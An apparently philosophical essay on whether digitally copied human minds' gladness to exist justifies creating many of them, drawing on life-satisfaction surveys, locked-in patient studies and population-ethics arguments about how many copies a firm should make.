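Many people would not repeat their lives unchanged. In a survey of young people in Northern Ireland by ARK (2018), a social research centre, 43 per cent agreed that they would have their lives the same way if they could live them over, and 38 per cent disagreed. Among the younger children ARK surveyed that year, 62 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. Neither survey question measures how many regret existing, since a teenager who would change a lot may still be very glad to be alive. A firm that asked its copies only whether they were glad to exist would not learn what they wanted to change.

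### Lives that look unbearable from outside

The best human evidence for trusting copies' judgments of their own lives comes from people living in conditions most of us would dread. According to Sotala and Gloor, when researchers asked hospital patients with severe illnesses about various conditions, a majority thought that needing a feeding tube, being incontinent or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. These were mostly forecasts about conditions the patients had not experienced, and people who live with such conditions often judge them differently.

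Patients in a locked-in state are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and usually communicate with their eyes. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, contacted the carers of 103 such patients in Poland, all with ALS. Twenty-five carers responded, and the researchers interviewed 19 patients for three to four hours each, many through an eye-tracker. All 17 patients who had a feeding tube and a ventilator connected through the windpipe said they would choose them again. The carers, mostly close family, thought the patients were more depressed than the patients said they were. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, also note that earlier studies found patients' quality of life to be better than carers and relatives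 assume. Someone who finds an emulation's life horrible to imagine may likewise be underestimating how good it is for the emulation.

The Polish study also bears on consent. Twelve of the 17 patients had received the ventilator in an emergency, and seven of those had no information about it beforehand. There was no detectable difference in quality of life, depression or wish to die between patients who had planned the treatment and those who hadn't. With so few patients, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. Still, it seems that a person can wholeheartedly endorse something she never agreed to, and that having agreed need not make her happier with it. It may also matter that Polish law gave these patients no way to have the ventilator switched off. A copy can't undo her creation either, and people may more readily accept what they can't reverse.

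Eight of the 19 patients rated their lives below zero and would still choose the same treatment again. Zero was halfway between the best and worst times of the patient's own life, so a negative score doesn't show that a life is worse than nothing. On another questionnaire, which let patients choose the five areas of life that mattered most to them, only two patients scored below the midpoint. An objective-list theorist would object that people shouldn't be able to raise their scores by leaving out friendship or speech.

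Some people evidently want to go on with lives they rate poorly, and some would let their lives end even though they are content with them. In France, *A survey on self-assessed well-being* invited 168 members of a patients' association to take part and reported results for 65. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, 72 per cent of those 65 said they were happy, but 58 per cent would not want resuscitation if their hearts stopped. If the same patients answered both questions, at least 30 per cent said they were happy and did not want resuscitation.

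Newspapers reported that most locked-in patients are happy. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre called this false, noting that the survey had gone to the carers of 168 patients. The 47 happy patients were 28 per cent of that group. If everyone missing from the results was happy too, the true figure would be 89 per cent, and we can't tell from the survey where between the two it lies. Follow-up studies suggest that the contentment lasts, at least among patients researchers can still reach. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, questioned 39 patients twice, six years apart, and nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life.

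Contented people may still be suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49 per cent of 51 patients said they were in pain, and most of them had not told clinical staff. A firm that waits for its copies to complain could similarly miss a lot of discomfort.

Poverty is closer to the copies' situation than paralysis is. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, asked nearly 20,000 people in seven countries to imagine having a painless fatal disease that a drug could delay. Eight per cent did not want the drug even if it was free, 27 per cent did not want it if it would halve their household's income, and 53 per cent did not want it if it would leave them in poverty for life. From further questions with varying lifespans, the researchers estimated that people consider losing a year of life about as bad as spending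 1.33 years in poverty. On that estimate, a year in poverty has about a quarter of the value of an ordinary year. The method assumes that poverty is never worse than death, so this value could not have been negative.

A critic of copying could cite this against Hanson, who infers from the choices of the poor that their lives were worth living. But most respondents were not poor and had to imagine poverty. In Nigeria, the poorest of the seven countries, the average answers imply that a year in poverty keeps 44 per cent of its value, compared with 29 per cent across all seven. Nigerians may know poverty better, or it may lower their standard of living by less. Respondents were also presumably thinking of hunger and bad housing, which emulations would not experience.

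People also tend to prefer the kind of life they already have. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between happier lives and healthier ones. Happier people were more likely to choose the happier lives, and healthier people the healthier ones. This preference could explain why outsiders underrate a copy's life and why the copy may overrate it.

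### Wanting, liking and looking inward

Experiments on animals suggest that the brain handles wanting something and enjoying it separately. When the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues destroyed the dopamine supply in rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved beside their food. But when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, the rats still made the facial movements that rats make when something tastes good. More recently, Berridge's laboratory stimulated part of the amygdala whenever a rat touched an electrified rod, and some rats kept going back for the shock, so they seemed to want something that hurt them.

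A copy's approval of its life involves judgment as well as desire, unlike a rat's return to a rod. But if wanting and liking can separate in an animal's brain, they can probably separate in an emulation of a human one. Hanson said on Minds Almost Meeting that evolution is a good guide to the parts of our minds we can't inspect, and that it has probably made us want to survive. That is plausible, but it isn't a reason to expect that we enjoy living.

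Benatar thinks people systematically overrate their lives. In *Better Never to Have Been*, he cites evidence that we remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and get used to misfortune. He adds that we judge our lives by comparing them with other people's, so we overlook the bad things that everyone shares. This last bias could be very strong in a clan, where a copy who works twelve hours a day may not think her hours are long if every copy she knows works the same hours. Contestabile cites contrary research that negative events are more memorable than positive ones and harder to get used to. If that is right, most people rate their lives fairly highly even though they remember the bad events better.

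Marsh argues only that we may be such unreliable judges of our lives that many would-be parents can't know whether their child's life will be good. He does not claim, as Benatar does, that our lives are bad. Schwitzgebel doubts that we can reliably report even our present feelings. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, he describes his wife telling him he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He looks inward, finds no anger and denies it, but she turns out to have read his face correctly. Pallies cites Schwitzgebel's work as a reason to take pessimism seriously.

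If Schwitzgebel is right, asking copies every hour how they feel would not remove all the error. But unreliable introspection can make a life seem worse than it is as easily as better, so it supports Marsh's uncertainty more than Benatar's pessimism. It also doesn't mean that outsiders generally judge a person's feelings better than the person does. Schwitzgebel's wife could see his face and had known him for years, but the Polish patients' carers lived with them and still misjudged their mood.

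### One mind in several conditions

These human findings only partly apply to a clan. Emulations would have human psychology, so we should expect a good last week to colour their memories, and we should expect them to rate their lives too highly on a questionnaire that lets them choose what matters. Percentages, such as 72 per cent of some group being happy, are much less useful for judging a clan descended from one person, especially if a firm chose her for her attitude.

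Copying would also allow an experiment that nobody can run on humans. Two people may score their lives differently because their lives or temperaments differ, or because they use the scale differently. Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* explains that researchers usually assume one person's 6 out of 10 means the same as another's. For copies started from the same saved state, that assumption would be almost exactly true at first.

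Suppose the firm makes 200 copies of the lawyer and assigns them at random, half to twelve-hour days and half to six-hour days, with the same pay and surroundings. As a simple model, let a copy's score be R = c + kW, where W is her welfare, c is the lawyer's general tendency to approve of things, and k is how strongly her answers respond to her welfare. The difference between the groups' average scores is then

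R₆ − R₁₂ = k(W₆ − W₁₂).

The tendency to approve, c, cancels out when the two groups are compared. If the copies with shorter days give clearly higher scores, the long hours are probably bad for the other copies in some way, even if everyone in both groups is glad to exist.

If the scores are the same, either the hours make no difference to her, or k is close to zero and she would give the same answer in almost any life. To find out which, the firm could give a third group a plainly worse day, with a constant loud hum in the office. If their scores don't fall either, her copies' gladness is almost no evidence that their lives are going well. The firm would have to repeat these tests for every clan, since 300 copies of one lawyer reveal the temperament of only one person.

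Copies in worse conditions might gradually lower their standards, which would hide some of the difference. The firm could therefore give each copy a month on each schedule, with half the copies starting on each, and ask which month she would rather repeat. It should also ask her at random moments how she feels, since her choice may depend on how each month ended.

None of these comparisons shows whether W is above zero. To find out, the firm could offer copies the skipping study's choice for real. At random moments, it would offer to pause a copy while someone else finished her task, and deduct the skipped time from her lifespan. If she accepts whenever she is working, she apparently considers her work worse than experiencing nothing. If she refuses, she wants the time, though she may not enjoy it.

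In principle, the firm could also examine the emulation directly. A commenter in the online discussion *What is a neutral life like?* suggests that judgments of how intense a feeling is may come from parts of the brain that don't produce the feeling. Two people could then feel the same and report different intensities. In an emulation, a researcher who knew which parts were which could alter only the judging part and watch the scores change. But Hanson's method copies a brain without explaining how it works, so it would not supply that knowledge. Agreement among a thousand identical copies about how they feel would not confirm their reports either, because they would all make the same mistakes of introspection.

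Finding out how the lawyer's copies answer when their lives are bad requires giving a few of them bad lives. It seems fair to ask a volunteer to accept a noisy afternoon when she might find herself in any of the groups. But the firm wants to know about decades of work, and copies who would complain about noise after one afternoon might have stopped mentioning it after ten years. Testing that directly would require putting copies through ten bad years.

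## What endorsement says about how many copies to make

Suppose the firm could solve all these measurement problems. Every copy who says she is glad to exist means it and is right that her life is good for her. The firm still has to decide how many copies to make, and on a fixed budget, making more leaves less for each. It could make 1,000 copies with a welfare of 1 each, where 0 is a life no better or worse than none, or 100 copies with a welfare of 8 each. The larger group would work twelve-hour days, while the smaller group would work six-hour days and have savings. Everyone in either group would be glad to exist.

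### A thousand at 1 or a hundred at 8

Someone who adds up welfare will prefer the 1,000 copies, whose total is 1,000 against 800, while someone who cares about the average will prefer the 100 copies, whose average is 8 against 1. Endorsement can't settle the disagreement, because copies at 1 and copies at 8 both say yes. If the firm counted the yeses, 1,000 copies would beat 100 even if the lives of the 1,000 were worth only 0.01 each. If it used percentages, the groups would tie at 100%. A more detailed survey could record each copy's welfare, but the firm already has those numbers.

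Asking the copies which plan they prefer doesn't help. If the firm has made 1,000 copies, about 900 of them exist only because it chose the larger number, and they will probably be glad it did. If it has made 100, each has much more than it would have had under the other plan, so they will be glad of that choice too.

A defender of the larger group might ask a copy to choose without knowing whether she will be one of those created. With 1,000 possible copies, the smaller plan gives her a one-in-ten chance of a life worth 8, an average of 0.8, so she should prefer the larger plan, which guarantees her a life worth 1. But this treats never existing as an outcome worth 0 to someone, and if a copy is never created, there is no one to have that outcome.

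The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes well-known problems with both ways of ranking the groups. If the firm could afford 20,000 copies with a welfare of 0.1 each, the total would be 2,000, better than either plan. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion, because a huge population with lives barely worth living can rank above a smaller one with excellent lives. Some philosophers accept it, and others argue that almost every credible theory leads to some version of it. Averaging avoids it, but if existing people have an average welfare of 9, adding even the 100 copies at 8 counts as making things worse. By this measure, adding people in slightly milder agony to a world where everyone is in agony would also count as an improvement.

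A compromise, which the philosopher John Broome has defended, counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some critical level c. The two plans are then equally good when

1,000(1 − c) = 100(8 − c),

which gives c ≈ 0.22. With any higher critical level, the 100 copies are better. But if c is 2, the 1,000 glad copies count as −1,000, while 100 miserable copies at −5 count as only −700. It would then be better to create the miserable ones, which Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion.

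### Copies who would not otherwise exist

The firm may not need to find the best number of copies if nobody can complain about the number it picks. Parfit noticed that a choice affecting who will exist can easily leave nobody with grounds for complaint. If Harman's fourteen-year-old waits ten years to have a baby, she will be a better mother, but she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. If she has a child now and his life is worth living, he can't say that waiting would have been better for him. Yet most people think she should wait. This is the non-identity problem, and it challenges anyone who believes that a choice can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Most courts have reasoned as that belief suggests when rejecting "wrongful life" suits, which are brought on behalf of disabled children who would not have existed without the negligence they complain of.

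The firm faces this problem when it chooses whom to copy. Even if a translator's copies would have enjoyed the job far more than the lawyer's do, the lawyer's copies have lost nothing, because they would not exist if the firm had copied the translator instead.

Choosing how many copies to make of one lawyer is different. The firm can start copy 1 from the same saved state, on the same machine and at the same moment, whether it makes 100 copies or 1,000. Copy 1 seems to be the same person either way. So if the firm makes 1,000, she can complain that she got 1 when she could have had 8. So can 99 others, but not the remaining 900, who wouldn't exist if the firm had made only 100. It would be odd if the firm could get rid of those hundred complaints by using Monday's saved state for one plan and Tuesday's for the other.

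Shulman and Bostrom leave open the possibility that every copy is the lawyer herself. If so, the firm is deciding how well to treat someone who already exists, and the non-identity problem doesn't arise.

### The child sold for a yacht

Kavka (1982), in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, describes a couple who sign a binding contract to conceive a child and sell it at birth to a wealthy man as a slave for $50,000. Without the contract, they would have conceived at a different time or not at all, so this child would never have existed. *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010) retells a version in which the couple want the money for a yacht and the master is fairly enlightened. The child grows up insisting that his life is worth living. The contract hasn't made him worse off, but almost everyone thinks the couple did something wrong.

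David Boonin accepts that they did nothing wrong. He suggests that we condemn such choices because a low quality of life usually means that someone has made a person worse off, and we forget that here it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that philosophers have had this distinction clearly in mind since Parfit and still feel that such choices are wrong.

Another possibility is that the couple violated the child's right not to be born a slave, even though this didn't make him worse off. James Woodward compares this to an airline agent refusing to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saved Smith's life, but it still wronged him. But an enslaved couple who have a child they can't free would violate the same right, and it seems harsh to call that wrong. Hallie Liberto's account, which appeals to exploitation,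 can distinguish the two couples, because the first couple take unfair advantage of their child to buy a yacht, while the enslaved couple take advantage of nobody.

Even if the thousand copies can really leave, and so are not slaves, a firm can still exploit them. A firm that makes 1,000 copies at 1 because they earn it more than 100 copies at 8 resembles the couple with the yacht. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), which discusses a company that creates a mind called Emma, points out a further difference from parents: raising children is an important part of a worthwhile life for many people, whereas a company has no welfare of its own. A charity that made the 1,000 copies only because it wanted more people to enjoy being alive would be harder to criticise, since it would gain nothing from their long hours.

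### Glad to be born, and still wronged

Parfit thought that a child who is glad to exist would probably waive any right his parents had violated by creating him. In *Persons in Prospect*, David Velleman replies that the child can be glad to exist and still have a complaint. He imagines the son of the fourteen-year-old asking her whether she wishes she hadn't had a baby so young. If she is honest, she says yes. But when he asks whether she wishes he had never been born, she says not at all. She regrets him when she thinks of him as "the child I had at fourteen", but she loves the boy in front of her. He can hold both attitudes toward himself, and tell her that he is glad to be alive but that she was wrong to have a child then.

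Velleman thinks the mother could not have counted her son's gladness beforehand as a reason to have him. That gladness comes from his attachment to himself, and before he existed there was no one to be attached to. Velleman finds it rather cruel to give people lives that this attachment will more or less force them to be thankful for. This directly challenges Pallies, who thinks that expected approval weakens the reason against creating someone, even if the approval comes from attachment.

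Velleman also doubts that the child's waiver would be valid. People who waive a right can normally insist on it instead, but this child can only waive his right or complain when it is too late to help him. In another of Velleman's examples, someone promises to help you with a risky project, knowing he will break the promise. You start the project because of the promise and are later glad you did, but this doesn't justify his false promise. The firm would be in a similar position if it got the lawyer's agreement by promising to help her copies when it never meant to.

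On Velleman's view, parents owe their children the best start they can give to children, whichever children they end up having. This counts in favour of making 100 copies rather than 1,000. Velleman doesn't think that a worse start harms even a person who would have existed either way, because her concern for herself covers her past and future and not the lives she might have had. So copy number 1 of the 1,000 can't complain of having lost 7, but she and the other 999 can all complain that the firm gave too little thought to what a human life needs.

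His standard may be too strict. Taken literally, it would require the firm to make one copy with a welfare of 8.1 instead of 100 copies with a welfare of 8 each. It is hard to believe that making the 100 would wrong anyone, even if, as he says, we have no duty to create any particular number of people beyond keeping humanity from dying out.

### Reasons that require and reasons that permit

Theron Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, holds that the suffering in a possible life is a reason against creating it, and can make creating it wrong. The happiness in that life is a different kind of reason, which can make creating it permissible but never a duty, because nobody exists to complain if a happy person isn't created.

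Pummer's main example is Amy, whose life would contain 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. You may create her, because the happiness is enough to justify the suffering, but you don't have to. Suppose you could instead create Bobby, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. Pummer argues that it would then be wrong to create Amy, because her life contains extra suffering and no extra happiness to justify it. Amy has no complaint overall, since her life is well worth living, but she can still complain about the six months. This solves the non-identity problem for her case without appealing to total welfare.

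To apply this to the firm's choice, we need to know how much happiness and suffering each copy would have. Suppose each copy would have 5 units of happiness and 4 of suffering if the firm made 1,000 copies, and 9 units of happiness and 1 of suffering if it made 100.

| | 1,000 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Total happiness | 5,000 | 900 |
| Total suffering | 4,000 | 100 |
| Total welfare | 1,000 | 800 |

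The larger group would suffer 3,900 units more, which is a strong reason to make the smaller one. The extra 4,100 units of happiness might still make it permissible to create the larger group. Pummer leaves open how such amounts add up across different people, but on his view the firm has no duty to make the 1,000 and may always choose to make none. Hanson counts the scenario's trillions of good lives in its favour, while Pummer's view implies that they can only help make it permissible to create.

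If none of the copies would suffer at all, the 900 additional copies have no complaint, on Pummer's view, about having only 1. Pummer suspects that the many people who would still put a much happier group first are not really imagining lives without suffering, in which a person would never be even mildly bored. Few people who draft contracts for twelve hours a day live like that. He also thinks that you should make the same person happier if you can do so without making anyone worse off. Copy number 1 therefore still has a complaint about getting 1 instead of 8, although the happiness of the extra copies might outweigh it.

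The larger group is harder to defend if we don't assume that every life is good. Pummer suspects that one life of unbroken suffering could be an acceptable side effect of creating billions of very happy people, but not of creating marginally happy people, however many there were. A firm that makes millions of copies at subsistence wages is likely to make a few who are miserable, and the others may not be happy enough to justify that suffering.

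### People outside the clan

The lawyer might reply that the firm showed her both plans and she knowingly chose the 1,000. If she has authority over her copies' lives, this may be a good answer to copy number 1. It doesn't answer people outside the clan, because her consent doesn't cover them, just as a homeowner's consent to a factory next door doesn't cover the neighbours.

The other contract lawyers have the most obvious grievance, but a fall in pay doesn't by itself show that anyone has wronged them. A shopkeeper doesn't need her rivals' consent to open a shop, and clients gain from cheaper contracts. Copying differs in how far it can lower pay. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a wage just high enough to keep an emulation running may be too low for a human to survive on.

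The displaced lawyers would then need support, and the copies could compete for that too. Suppose a state divides $100 million a year equally among 10,000 people, or $10,000 each. If a million copies become entitled to the same payment, everyone gets about $99, which might be enough for a copy but not for a human. Shulman and Bostrom note that if the state instead spent the money wherever it bought the most life, it might pay for a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's.

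The copies' gladness makes this conflict harder to resolve. Before the copies are made, outsiders can say nobody has a duty to create more people. Afterwards, the copies are people who want to go on living and could live for a very long time if someone paid for their hardware. Shulman and Bostrom think such minds might have an especially strong claim to assistance, because dying young is a greater loss for someone who could have lived long. The outsiders therefore need a say before the firm makes the copies.

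Votes raise a similar problem, but without the benefit of cheaper contracts. In a town with 10,000 voters, 1,000 copies would cast about 9 per cent of the votes, and 51,000 would cast about 84 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that giving digital people some rights could make a takeover easier, because they would have more legitimate power. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who duplicates herself might have to share her vote with her copies. The lawyer and her thousand copies would then each have 1/1,001 of a vote. This protects the other voters, but if a copy is a separate person, she has lost almost all her political power through a decision she had no part in. Shulman and Bostrom would test such a rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans who could duplicate themselves at will. They expect we would change our constitutions in some such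 way.

They also propose a compromise over resources. If digital minds got 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent, someone who cares only about total welfare would lose almost nothing. Humans might still get most of what they want, because digital minds would make the world much richer. But this split wouldn't settle how many copies the firm should make, since the digital minds' share could support many lives at 1 or fewer at 8.

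Another of their suggestions would affect the number of copies more directly. Lawmakers could require anyone who creates a mind to post a bond large enough to meet its needs. Suppose a firm has a budget of 1,000 units and the cheapest copy costs one unit to run. The firm could afford 1,000 copies, but only 200 if the law also required a four-unit bond for each. Lawmakers would have to set the bond before any of the copies existed, and the 200 would presumably be as glad to be alive as the 1,000 would have been.
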